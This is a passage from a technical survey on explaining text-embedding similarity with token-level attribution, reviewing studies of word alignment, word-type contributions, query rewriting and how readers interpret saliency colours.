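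*Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unbalanced Word Alignment* (Arase, Bao and Yokoi, 2023) reports results on one dataset in which about 64 per cent of words had no partner. Plain optimal transport on BERT's token vectors reached an F1 of only 20.6 out of 100. Adding regularisation, which spreads the weight thinly over many cells, and dropping the cells below a threshold raised the F1 to 88.8 with the same vectors. Partial transport, which moves only a set fraction of the weight, reached 92.2 with the same two additions. The F1 scores also count words correctly left without a partner, and Arase and colleagues tuned the threshold on examples that people had marked.

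### Ten language pairs

Opitz and colleagues used both rules in a 2026 study of matrices from XPLAINSIM, their package for computing integrated Jacobians. The texts were English sentences and their translations into Bulgarian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Hungarian, Italian, Portuguese, Russian, Slovenian and Spanish. Each language pair had about 200 test sentences with about 4,000 hand-marked word links. Four of the five models had been trained to embed texts in many languages. The fifth, XLM-R, is a general multilingual language model without that training. The baseline was a diagonal matrix, which links words by position alone.

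| Model | Mutual best match: precision | Recall | F1 | Optimal transport: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.527 | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.520 | 0.470 | 0.494 |
| M-MPNet | 0.797 | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.636 | 0.578 | 0.606 |
| M-MiniLM | 0.799 | 0.371 | 0.507 | 0.662 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| M-E5-Base | 0.775 | 0.477 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| M-GTE | 0.779 | 0.444 | 0.566 | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.637 |

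The diagonal baseline had an F1 of 0.253. XLM-R scored less than half that with mutual best match and nearly twice that with optimal transport, although the encoder and its attribution scores were the same. Precision barely changed, but recall rose from 0.064 to 0.470, or from roughly 260 to 1,900 of the 4,000 links. The most likely reason recall was so low with mutual best match is that a few words in each sentence are the highest-scoring match for many others, as "Hund" is in the example.

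A pale or muddled matrix is poor evidence that an encoder ignores word correspondences. Readers of a raw matrix mostly notice the darkest cells, which is closer to mutual best match than to transport. With XLM-R, they would probably conclude that the encoder hardly matches translated words at all. The matrix does contain a good deal of information about which words correspond, but much of it is in how the paler cells rank once words that already have better partners are excluded. Nobody can work that out by eye for two 20-word sentences, which produce 400 cells.

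The clean links also need some caution. The assumption that every word has a partner comes from optimal transport, not the encoder, though it is roughly true of translations. Opitz and colleagues chose their threshold, 0.029, because it worked best on separate sentences with human links. Their only baseline is the diagonal, so the study doesn't show whether integrated Jacobians find more correct links than a direct comparison of token vectors, which takes far less computation.

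### What agreement with people can show

All these tests measure plausibility. The cruder of the two toy encoders for "flood insurance" and "storm cover" shows why plausibility differs from faithfulness. Its faithful matrix has the same score in every cell, so it can match human links only by chance. A method that linked "flood" to "storm" and "insurance" to "cover" would have a perfect F1 but be wrong about the encoder.

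A program can produce good links without explaining an encoder. *Logic Constrained Pointer Networks for Interpretable Textual Similarity* (2020) treats iSTS as a task in its own right and trains a model to predict the links between chunks. Someone could print these links next to any similarity score, including one that depends on a letterhead.

When the links come from an encoder's own numbers, agreement with human matches well above a baseline shows that the encoder has information about which words correspond, but not that the similarity depends on those links. With average pooling, every pair of tokens across the two texts contributes to the similarity, whether or not the tokens are related. A dense matrix at the last layer therefore represents the calculation accurately, while a few clean links leave out many of the pairs that contribute to it.

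Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Interpretable Semantic Textual Similarity via Optimal Transport-based Contrastive Sentence Learning*, regard averaging as flawed because it includes unrelated pairs. They replace it with a similarity that uses only each token's best match, much like ColBERT's. For RoBERTa without further training, the F1 on iSTS rose from 61.7 to 82.4 for captions and from 52.0 to 88.9 for headlines. The rule for choosing links, mutual best match between chunks, stayed the same, but the similarity being explained changed, so both sets of links could be faithful. If a developer kept the averaging encoder but displayed the best-match links because they look better, the explanation would become more plausible and less faithful.

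### Marking differences instead of matches

A person comparing two versions of a document may want to see only what differs. Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, converted the iSTS marks into difference labels for this purpose. A word's label is near 0 if its chunk has a close partner and near 1 if the chunk has a poor partner or none. Vamvas and Sennrich also relabeled opposites, such as "higher" and "lower", as differences.

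They tested several ways of predicting these labels with XLM-R. The most successful compares the tokens' last-layer vectors, $x_i$ in one text and $y_j$ in the other, and looks for each token's best match:

$$\text{diff}(i)=1-\max_j\cos(x_i,y_j).$$

Another method removes a token's vector from the average and records how much the similarity of the two texts changes. With a version of XLM-R trained to embed sentences, the rank correlation with the human labels, multiplied by 100, was 64.4 for best matches and 29.6 for removal. When the researchers added paraphrases, in which no word should count as different, the correlations fell to 62.3 and 9.8.

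Yet removal measures an effect on the encoder's similarity score, which the best-match method never uses. A lawyer looking for changed clauses should prefer best matches, but these correlations don show that best matches are also better for explaining why the encoder gave two contracts a similarity of 0.9. Removal is only a rough guide to that too, because Vamvas and Sennrich did not rerun the encoder on the shortened text, so the remaining vectors still contained traces of the removed word.

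Sometimes there is no single right answer to compare with. Vamvas and Sennrich give the example of "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The two phrases differ in meaning, but it is unclear which words a person should mark.

Real documents are harder still. For *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) had students mark differences between the English version of 224 Swiss government pages and the German, French and Italian versions. One German page had a whole paragraph about emergency calls that was missing from the English one. The rank correlation between two annotators ranged from 43.6 for French to 65.1 for Italian. For German it was initially 9.4, and rose to 56.1 after the researchers replaced one annotator's work.

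The best-match method with the same kind of XLM-R encoder had a correlation of 44.9 on artificial English–German documents assembled from iSTS and other sentences, but only 19.2 on the real pages. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024, was trained on the artificial documents and fell from 81.6 on those to 3.9 on the real pages. A high score on short, tidy sentence pairs is a poor guide to how well a method marks up real pages.

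### Do stronger encoders match words better?

Opitz and colleagues suggest that M-E5-Base and M-GTE, which had the highest F1 in their study, do well in multilingual search partly because they match words well. The choice of rule makes less difference for the better models, which the researchers take as a sign that stronger models rely on a hidden set of discrete links.

The figures partly support this. M-MPNet and M-E5-Base both started as XLM-R and match words considerably better than it does, so training for embeddings seems to help. But the four trained models' F1 scores with optimal transport range only from 0.606 to 0.638, and so few results this close together can't establish a trend. M-MiniLM, a compact model with 384 numbers per token, is within 0.006 of the best.

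Lee and colleagues found that a model can get better at rating sentence similarity without getting much better at matching words. Embedding training raised BERT's average correlation with human similarity ratings from 52.3 to 81.7, but its F1 on iSTS only went from 82.5 to 83.0 for captions and from 86.0 to 85.8 for headlines. For RoBERTa, both measures improved a lot. Training BERT with best matches instead of averages gave almost the same correlation, 82.1, but raised F1 to 87.3 for captions and 90.6 for headlines.

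The comparison by Wastl and colleagues also shows that a newer or larger encoder doesn't always match words better. The encoder that Opitz and colleagues call M-GTE had a correlation of 31.2 on the artificial English–German documents, well below the 44.9 of the older XLM-R encoder. Qwen3-Embedding, a much newer model, had 41.6 with 4 billion parameters and 40.9 with 8 billion. These scores come from last-layer vectors, not attribution, so they don't refute the finding on translations.

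M-GTE may have a higher F1 than XLM-R because it matches words better, or because integrated Jacobians describe it more accurately, since the numerical error and the effect of padding both vary between encoders. A researcher cannot separate these explanations using human links, but can do so by testing the links that people rejected. If a matrix strongly links "sleeps" to "Hund", the researcher can replace "sleeps" with other verbs and embed the sentence again, then repeat the test with "Hund" replaced as well. If the effect of changing the verb depends strongly on whether "Hund" is there, the encoder does combine the two words, and the method was right to report the link even though no annotator would have drawn it.

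## What highlights show across whole collections of text

Replacing "sleeps" or "Hund" tests one link in one sentence pair, and few people have time to test many links this way. Several research groups instead compute scores for thousands of texts and average them by type of word, for example to see whether nouns contribute more to similarity than verbs. Word clouds on document maps pool scores in a similar way.

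### What averaging removes

Write a word's score in the $k$-th text as

$$s_k=t_k+b+\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $t_k$ is the contribution that the method should measure, $\varepsilon_k$ is an error that varies at random between texts, and $b$ is an error that is the same in every text. Averaging over $N$ texts divides the typical size of the random error by $\sqrt N$. A typical random error of 0.1 in a single text shrinks to about 0.001 over 10,000 texts, but $b$ stays the same size.

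Several errors from earlier sections behave like $b$. Scores for an unmodified encoder include an extra 1 from padding, a word's score at a middle layer includes contributions from its neighbours, and BiLRP does not count a word's role in directing attention elsewhere. If such an error raises the scores of nouns in one sentence, it probably does so in most, and more data only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Averaging can also hide real effects. A word has an average effect of zero if it raises similarity by 0.2 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half.

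### Which kinds of words carry similarity

Vasileiou and Eberle computed BiLRP scores for 1,379 pairs of general English sentences and added them up by part of speech. In Sentence-BERT, the largest contributions came from noun–noun pairs, noun–verb pairs and pairs of a noun with BERT's separator marker. Verb–verb and noun–adjective pairs also contributed a good deal. The researchers conclude that an encoder can estimate similarity quite well from a small but well-chosen set of such combinations.

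However, adding up scores favours common kinds of words. Two sentences with four nouns and one verb each contain 16 noun–noun pairs, 8 noun–verb pairs and one verb–verb pair, so an encoder that gave every pair of words the same score would produce the same order. Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because words such as "a" and "the" are also common but are not among the strongest English pairs. Average scores per pair would show how much of the nouns' lead remains after accounting for frequency.

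The profile is also a poor measure of how good an encoder is. Vasileiou and Eberle ran the same analysis on an ordinary BERT model, using the vector of its start marker as the embedding. The important combinations were similar to those in Sentence-BERT, though with different weights. But the rank correlation with human similarity ratings, multiplied by 100, was 20.3 for this model and 84.7 for Sentence-BERT, so matching nouns alone does not explain why Sentence-BERT is better.

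The contributions of different word pairs vary with the language. In German translations of the sentences, pairs of determiners such as "eine" and "eine" contributed much more than in English. Vasileiou and Eberle suggest that this is because German determiners can express quantity as well as mark a noun as definite or indefinite. When a multilingual BERT model compared English sentences with German ones, noun–noun and verb–verb pairs contributed less than they did within English. The correlations with human ratings also fell, from 47–59 within single languages to 25–36 for mixed pairs. Based on the highlights, a plausible reason for this drop is that the model has trouble matching nouns and verbs across languages.

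They also examined 100 pairs of biomedical sentences. Among the quarter with the highest predicted similarity, the strongest links in Sentence-BERT joined identical or related words, such as "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "mutual" with "mutually". In SGPT, the encoder built on a left-to-right language model, the strongest links included "miR-223" (a molecule that regulates genes) with "regulates". The researchers infer that SGPT is better at matching specialist vocabulary. The evidence is thin because it comes from the five strongest links in 25 sentence pairs. SGPT's correlation with expert ratings was also only slightly higher, at 69.6 compared with 66.7 for Sentence-BERT.

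Möller and colleagues looked at grammatical roles instead. They ran a parser on the same 1,379 general sentence pairs and counted the roles of the word pairs that scored in the top 10 per cent for each sentence pair. Subject–subject pairs were the most frequent, at about 7 per cent. Chance would give about 1 per cent for two ten-word sentences with one subject each, because only one of their 100 word pairs joins the two subjects. Pairs of main predicates and pairs of objects were also frequent. Words with the same role dominated the top scores, which the researchers take as a sign that encoders match the major roles before other relations.

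Their two encoders agreed well on these same-role pairs but not on mixed ones. In the unmodified encoder, subject–predicate was the most frequent mixed relation. In the retrained encoder, it ranked 14th among all relations, and subject–object pairs were much more common. This disagreement remained after averaging over 1,379 sentence pairs, so it must come from a real difference between the encoders or from a consistent error in the approximate scores.

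### Sentences built to separate the causes

In ordinary sentence pairs, words with the same meaning tend to have the same grammatical role. If both sentences describe a man playing a guitar, "man" is probably the subject of both. An encoder that ignored grammar and matched "man" with "man" would still produce many subject–subject links.

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*, avoided this problem by constructing the sentences themselves and using no attribution. They varied the words and the grammar, then used regression to estimate how much each feature affected the similarity. In simplified form, the calculation is

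$$\text{similarity}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,(\text{shared nouns})+\beta_2\,(\text{shared verb})+\dots+\text{error},$$

where each $\beta$ is the change in similarity that goes with one feature while the others stay fixed. Sharing the nouns that name the participants raised similarity more than sharing the predicate, long modifiers or additional phrases. The exact roles of the participants were largely irrelevant.

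By this finding, "The nurse thanked the pilot" should be very close to "The pilot thanked the nurse", and closer than to a sentence in which a farmer thanks a baker. The regression therefore supports the attribution studies on the importance of nouns, but it conflicts with the idea that encoders start by matching grammatical roles. It is the better evidence on this point because its sentences, unlike ordinary ones, separate roles from words. Möller and colleagues say that their results support the earlier conclusions about participants, and the many subject–object links in their retrained encoder are what we would expect if roles matter little.

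### Words that score high wherever they appear

Möller and colleagues also asked whether some words always count for more than others. They computed token-pair matrices for 148,315 pairs of Quora questions, tracing the scores back to layer eight. When the same word appeared in both questions of a pair, they recorded the score linking its two occurrences. They then averaged the scores for each word that had at least 30.

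In the unmodified encoder, "auckland" (0.737) and "cambodia" (0.713) had the highest averages. Emotion words such as "anger" and "boredom" also scored high, as did assorted topic words such as "furniture". In the retrained encoder, the numbers 2500 and 1500 ranked highest, whereas in the unmodified encoder no number ranked above 91st. Punctuation and special markers scored close to zero in both encoders. The table shows some of the averages.

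| Word | Retrained encoder, exact scores | Unmodified encoder, approximate scores |
|---|---|---|
| anger | 0.236 | 0.477 |
| vocabulary | 0.218 | 0.449 |
| pune | 0.205 | 0.472 |
| kerala | 0.182 | 0.461 |
| hacking | 0.181 | 0.503 |
| comma | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The rankings agree fairly well, with a correlation of 0.81, but the unmodified encoder's scores for these five words are at least twice as high. Part of the difference may come from the extra 1 that padding adds to that encoder's total. If so, the extra goes mainly to content words, since the comma gets none of it. Averaging cannot show how much of the difference comes from padding and how much from the encoder. The researchers also ran the unmodified encoder on the full set of more than 400,000 question pairs, and the ranking barely changed (correlation above 0.99). This rules out random error as a problem, but a consistent error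 would have affected both runs equally.

The scores for a given word varied little between questions. For "auckland", the standard deviation was 0.045. Möller and colleagues conclude that the effects of individual words are strong and consistent. But many of the questions about Auckland may resemble one another, in which case the small variation would be due as much to the questions as to the word.

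The most convincing evidence does not use attribution. The researchers took two unrelated sentences, "A puppy was born in X" and "How many hurricanes occur in X each year?", and replaced X with different place names. The similarity was above 0.3 for Auckland, Cambodia and Granville, but 0.19 for Europe and 0.13 for the USA. The place name clearly affects the similarity, and a less common name seems to raise it more. A search for a small town is therefore likely to return some results that share little with the query except the town.

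### Do encoders give more weight to informative words?

A mention of Auckland reveals more about a sentence's topic than a mention of "the" does. Before neural encoders, developers who averaged fixed word vectors often gave rare words more weight for this reason. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, tested whether contrastive learning, the usual training for embeddings, teaches encoders to do this without instructions. They measured how informative a word $w$ is by its information gain,

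$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_v P(v\mid w)\,\log\frac{P(v\mid w)}{P(v)},$$

where $P(v)$ is the overall frequency of the word $v$ and $P(v\mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. The result is close to zero for "the", because sentences with "the" contain much the same words as any others. It is large for a word that narrows down the topic.

They then computed each word's contribution to every coordinate of the embedding in 3,000 sentences, and combined each word's contributions into a length, which has no sign. The table gives the percentage of the variation in these lengths that information gain explains, before and after training for embeddings. SimCSE is a contrastive training method that works with or without labelled sentence pairs.

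| Training | Integrated gradients: before | After | Shapley values: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to SimCSE, unlabelled | 0.0 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| BERT to SimCSE, labelled | 0.0 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 19.1 |
| BERT to Sentence-BERT | 24.4 | 22.9 | 0.5 | 10.7 |
| RoBERTa to Sentence-RoBERTa | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| MPNet to all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 30.8 |

The percentage rises in nine of the ten comparisons, which supports the hypothesis. The exception is Sentence-BERT with integrated gradients. BERT already had 24.4 per cent in that comparison without any training for embeddings, because its token vectors are averaged there. The zeros for BERT in the first two rows are based on the vector of the start marker, so part of the apparent effect of SimCSE may come from teaching the model to use that marker at all. However, a steeper slope in the Sentence-BERT comparison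 means that a given increase in information gain went with a larger increase in the word's contribution after training.

The first row is the most worrying because, on the same encoder and the same sentences, one method finds a strong relationship and the other finds almost none. Kurita and colleagues rely on integrated gradients, partly because other researchers have called the Shapley-based method unreliable. But the two methods also used different reference inputs, padding for integrated gradients and masks for Shapley values. And for all-mpnet-base-v2, the Shapley values show the stronger relationship. More averaging would not show which method is right about a particular encoder.

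They also argue mathematically that contrastive training should produce this weighting. In the argument, the embedding is an average of fixed word vectors and similarity is a dot product. This leaves out context and cosine similarity, so the experiments are better evidence about real encoders.

### Stop words in a search model

If encoders give more weight to informative words, they should give little to stop words, the very common words such as "the" and "of". Opitz and colleagues tested this on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages, using a small MiniLM encoder that had been trained on part of it. They computed a token-pair matrix for each query and its relevant passage, then added up each passage word's scores across the whole query. For stop words, 97.6 per cent of these totals were within 0.05 of zero. The totals for content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. The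 researchers conclude that the model has learned to ignore stop words.

The 97.6 per cent is weak evidence on its own, because many content words also scored near zero. If the scores in a 60-token passage add up to 2, about the most that approximate scores can reach with cosine similarity, an equal split would give every token 0.033, which is already within 0.05 of zero. The useful comparison is the percentage of content words within 0.05 of zero, which the researchers do not give. The wide range of scores for content words does suggest a real difference, though a range depends on a few extreme values.

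A simple check would be to delete the stop words, embed the passages again and see whether the search results change. The results might change more than the scores suggest, because many words with tiny scores can matter together. Ignoring stop words could also sometimes do harm, since the list that Opitz and colleagues used includes "not".

### Embeddings and the key tokens of a text

In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) found a related pattern in larger encoders without computing attributions. They studied eight encoders built from language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. When such a language model generates text, its last step takes the dot product of an internal vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest dot products are the most likely to come next. Nie, Zhang and Wu replaced the internal vector with a text's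 embedding. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the top tokens included "disease", "birds" and "suscept".

Nie and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 Wikipedia texts. For most of the encoders, the ten highest-scoring tokens nearly always included at least one from the text. The same was true of the original language models, but their matching tokens were mostly words such as "and" and "the". They traced much of this difference to a single direction in the embedding space, the one along which the original models' embeddings vary most. Shifting an original model's embeddings along that direction was enough to bring more meaningful tokens to the top.

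This supports the idea that embeddings emphasise informative words, but it doesn't show which words produced the embedding. One of the top tokens for a text about a Game Boy Advance game was "Nintendo", which the text never mentions. A token can be close to an embedding because of what the whole text is about.

Nie and colleagues also replaced each document's embedding with a list of its highest tokens and their strengths, and report that searching with these lists kept about 80 per cent of the original quality. However, each list had at least 1,000 tokens, and the queries kept their own words. On two of the four test collections, the lists from one encoder did almost exactly as well as BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. The search results therefore do not show that a few key words can represent an embedding.

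### Rewriting queries with attribution scores

*Improving Neural Retrieval with Attribution-Guided Query Rewriting* (Garouani and Mothe, 2026) uses word scores to improve searches. The program runs a query, takes the top five documents, and uses integrated gradients to score each query word for its effect on the documents' relevance scores. It averages each word's score across the five documents and passes the averages and the query to Mistral-7B, a language model instructed to rewrite the query by keeping the high-scoring words and clarifying the low-scoring ones. The search model then runs the new query.

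In the question "What is actually in chicken nuggets?", "nuggets" scored 0.648, "chicken" scored 0.217, and every other word scored below 0.02. The language model rewrote the question as "What are the ingredients in chicken nuggets?" when it was given these scores, but only removed "actually" when it wasn't.

The researchers tested medical, financial and scientific collections with two search models. SPLADE represents a text by weights on vocabulary words, and TCT-ColBERT is an encoder trained to imitate ColBERT. The table gives nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

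| Collection, search model | Original query | High-scoring words only | Rewritten without scores | Rewritten with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, SPLADE | 0.335 | 0.228 | 0.298 | 0.364 |
| Financial, SPLADE | 0.341 | 0.244 | 0.288 | 0.337 |
| Scientific, SPLADE | 0.677 | 0.309 | 0.660 | 0.696 |
| Medical, TCT-ColBERT | 0.390 | 0.228 | 0.339 | 0.394 |
| Financial, TCT-ColBERT | 0.356 | 0.192 | 0.324 | 0.366 |
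| Scientific, TCT-ColBERT | 0.577 | 0.066 | 0.598 | 0.636 |

Rewriting with scores beat rewriting without them every time. It beat the original query in five cases out of six, usually by a small amount. The largest gain, 10 per cent in the last row, probably results from a mistake. In that row, the published nDCG values for the original queries are identical to those for mean average precision at all five cut-offs. At the first rank, nDCG should equal the share of queries whose top result is relevant. It does for the rewritten queries, but for the original queries the published values are 0.479 and 0.503 respectively. Mean average precision rose only from 0.577 to 0.592, less than 3 per cent.

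The experiment did not test random or shuffled scores, so the language model may have done better just because seeing each word listed with a number discouraged it from dropping any. It may also have needed only a hint that "chicken nuggets" matters more than "what is", which a table of word frequencies could supply without access to the search model. Since integrated gradients tend to favour informative words, frequency-based scores might well have been about as effective.

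Better search results therefore show only that the scores, or the way the program presented them, contained something useful, not that the scores were faithful. Swapping the scores between the two search models, SPLADE and TCT-ColBERT, would test faithfulness more directly. If each model's searches improved more with its own scores than with the other model's, the scores would have to contain information about the particular model.

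The column for high-scoring words is more informative about highlights. It gives the results when each query is cut down to the words that score above its average, much like the sufficiency test for classifiers. These results are far worse than those for the full queries. Garouani and Mothe conclude that low-scoring words often supply important context. If a query has two dark words and eight pale ones, the search may not work without the pale ones.

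### Early modern astronomical tables

Highlights had a more modest role in *Historical insights at scale* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2024), a study of how mathematical knowledge spread through 359 editions of astronomy textbooks printed between 1472 and 1650. The editions contain about 76,000 pages, and some 10,000 of these have numerical tables, too many for historians to compare by hand. The study used scanned images and no text embeddings, but it shows how researchers can use attribution as one part of a larger investigation.

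The researchers trained a network to recognise single digits, combined neighbouring digits into pairs such as "25", and described each page by how often each pair occurs. Pages with similar counts probably contain the same table, even if the printers used different layouts. BiLRP then highlighted the parts of two pages that made them similar. The highlights fell on matching numbers, whereas those for a general-purpose image network were much harder to interpret.

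The researchers also had evidence besides the highlights. On pages that experts had labelled, groups formed from the digit pairs were 90 per cent pure, compared with 64 per cent for the general-purpose network. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a sharp drop in the variety of printed tables between 1540 and 1560. To test this finding, the researchers removed one group of tables from the editions of Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician, and the drop disappeared. BiLRP made it more believable that the similarities came from numbers and not from ornaments or ruled lines, but the historical conclusion does not depend on it.

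### Checking the findings on larger encoders

The attribution studies of parts of speech, individual words and stop words all used encoders whose embeddings have at most 768 coordinates. Kurita and colleagues note that they tested no search models. The larger encoders that Nie and colleagues examined are older than the leading models of 2025 and 2026, and the pattern of key tokens did not appear in many encoders with fewer than a billion parameters. Results can therefore differ between small and large encoders, so the profile of Sentence-BERT may not describe Qwen-8B.

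Another reason for caution is that many recent encoders take an instruction describing the task as well as the text, and the instruction can change the highlights. When Nie and colleagues gave one encoder the sentence "I really enjoyed the movie last night", the top tokens were words such as "movie" and "cinema". When they added an instruction to classify the emotion, the top tokens became "joy" and "happiness". The instruction also changed which sentence was closest. Without it, the sentence was more similar to one about not enjoying the movie (0.821) than to one about having a great time at a film that afternoon (0.718). With it, the sentence about having a great time was closer (0.829, compared with 0.814). A finding that nouns account for most of the similarity may therefore not hold under a different instruction.

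Repeating the attribution studies on large encoders would take a great deal of computing. Vasileiou and Eberle report two minutes per pair, so their 1,379 sentence pairs take about 46 hours for one small encoder. With 4,096 coordinates, the same analysis needs about 11 million backward passes through a much larger network. The tests without attribution need far less computing and also work on commercial encoders. Trying the sentences about puppies and hurricanes with 50 place names takes 100 encoder runs, and the constructed sentences of Nikolaev and Padó need one run each.

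## How readers compare texts and what highlights do to their judgement

Even a perfectly faithful highlight is useful only if readers draw the right conclusion from it. This is probably harder with texts than with images, and experiments on single sentences show that readers often get it slightly wrong.

### Comparing images and comparing texts

Highlighted matches are harder to check in text than in images. If a program rates two photographs of cats as similar and colours the left ear in both, a viewer can see within seconds whether the ears have the same shape. If it compares two letters and colours "cover" in one and "protection" in the other, the match makes sense if both letters are about insurance, but not if the first is about the cover of a book. The reader therefore has to read the sentence around each word and keep one in mind while reading the other.

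A text of 200 tokens has roughly 150 English words, so most adults could read two such texts in little more than a minute. The token-pair matrix for the two texts has $200\times 200=40{,}000$ scores. Reading them all at one second each would take about 11 hours, so a program can show only a small selection.

There is little direct evidence that highlights are harder to check on texts than on images. A good experiment would show the same people highlighted pairs of photographs and texts, with some highlights deliberately wrong, and measure how quickly they notice the errors. Without such results, the claim rests on how people read and how designers summarise many items at once.

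*WIZMAP* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) describes a map viewer that labels text differently from other data. The program divides the map into square tiles, which become smaller as the user zooms in. For data such as images, it labels each tile with the items closest to the tile's average embedding. For text, it treats all the documents in a tile as one long document and shows the words that are frequent there but rare in other tiles. A typical photograph can serve as a label because people take it in at a glance, but they would have to stop and read a typical abstract. Labelling 1.8 million texts at three levels of detail took about 55 seconds on a laptop.

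The paper reports design practice rather than an experiment. It illustrates the tool with two imaginary users and leaves studies with real users to future work. The keywords describe the texts in a tile but don't explain why the encoder put those texts there. If an encoder grouped letters to a council by their angry tone, the label might still read "parking, cycle, bins".

For *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) interviewed 13 people who use embeddings in fields from machine learning to biology and the humanities. Eleven of them compared two embedding spaces by picking individual items and looking at their nearest neighbours. Six said they had no systematic way of choosing the items, and some worried about missing unexpected results. The researchers built a tool that finds the items whose neighbours differ most between the two spaces, and report that it made comparisons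 faster in a trial with 15 participants. Choosing the right items matters even more when they are documents rather than single words, because each neighbour is another text to read instead of one word in a short list.

### What people take a colour to mean

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people interpret word colours as intended. They showed 150 sentences from reviews to 50 paid online workers. Darker red marked words that were more important to a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

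The colours were random and differed between participants. A word's length or meaning therefore said nothing about its colour, and if either influenced the ratings, the influence had to come from the reader. The researchers analysed about 7,500 ratings with a statistical model that, in simplified form, is

$$\text{perceived importance}=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+\text{participant}+\text{sentence}.$$

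Each $f$ is a smooth curve fitted to the data. The last two terms account for differences between participants, such as a tendency to give high ratings, and differences between sentences. If people read the colours as intended, every curve except $f_1$ should be flat.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants broadly understood the display. But ratings also varied with several other factors. They rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The rise may be due to longer words having wider coloured boxes behind them. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because long sentences contain more shades and people save the top rating for the darkest. Ratings also rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences.

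Participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than neutral words of the same colour, which suggests that some were partly rating what they themselves considered important. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that there seemed to be no reason for it to matter. Others treated very pale words as if they had no colour.

Schuff and colleagues point out that people can misread scores that are entirely faithful. Suppose "tram" and "railways" each contribute exactly 0.2 to the similarity of two letters. They get the same shade, but the box behind "railways" is twice as wide, so readers will tend to think it mattered more. The red full stop is more worrying for text embeddings, because separator markers and sticky tokens can strongly affect an embedding, and a faithful method will colour them. Readers who discount colour on meaningless tokens will miss this effect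 even though the highlight shows it.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, using German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure again affected the ratings, although the rise with exposure levelled off about halfway through. The effect of word length levelled off at around 15 characters, possibly because German words are longer. Capital letters also affected the ratings. A third experiment used integrated gradients instead of random colours. Word length still had an effect, but sentence length and repeated exposure did not.

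Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, ran a similar study on 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Of the 100 participants whose ratings they analysed, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw Shapley-based scores. The table shows which factors other than colour itself had a statistically significant effect on the ratings in each experiment.

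| Factor | English reviews, random colours | German sentences, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients | English Wikipedia, random colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Repeated exposure | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Rank of the colour within its sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |

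Only word length had an effect every time. The effects of the other factors may depend on the language, the kind of text or the model's supposed task. A statistically significant effect can also be small, and the studies don't show how often these distortions would change anyone's decision.

### Neighbouring words

The 2023 study mainly tested whether the colour of one word changes how people read the next. The researchers treated two neighbouring words as a phrase if a parser grouped them together and they occurred together unusually often, as "New" and "York" do.

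With random colours, a darker "New" made "York" seem more important, but only when "York" had a medium shade. A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With Shapley-based scores, the increase within a phrase came from the word on the right and affected only pale words, while words of a medium shade showed the opposite effect.

The evidence that neighbouring words affect readers' judgement is stronger than the evidence about how they affect it. Jacovi and colleagues tested four neighbour effects with random colours. One was clearly significant ($p=0.002$), two were barely significant ($p=0.038$ and $0.049$), and one was not significant. They describe the study as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting.

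The leak inside a phrase may not be a mistake. "New York" is one name, and a reader who gives it one level of importance may be closer to the text's meaning than a display that splits it in two. A program could add up the word scores in a phrase and give the whole phrase one colour. If the scoring method is complete, the phrase scores still add up to the same total.

All these experiments involved a classifier, and people rated one word in one sentence. A reader of a token-pair matrix has to combine colours from two passages, which could make the distortions larger or simply different.

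### Trying to correct the colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third experiment, in which 60 people gave 9,000 ratings. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar chart above the words.

The bars all have the same width and are separate from the text, so a long word gets no more ink than a short one. The effect of word length disappeared with bar charts. They take up more room than colours, but they seem a sensible choice for a short passage.

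To correct the colours, the program used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. It then lightened or darkened those words in small steps until the predicted error was small. In three examples from the paper, this removed 84 to 100 per cent of the predicted error. The correction worked less well with real participants, as it replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting.

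The researchers conclude that the correction worked against the effect of repeated exposure, because ratings no longer drifted over time. But the drift was not statistically significant with ordinary colours in that experiment either, so there may have been little to correct. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions, including readers' tendency to judge a colour relative to the others in its sentence.

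### Whether highlights make readers faster or more accurate

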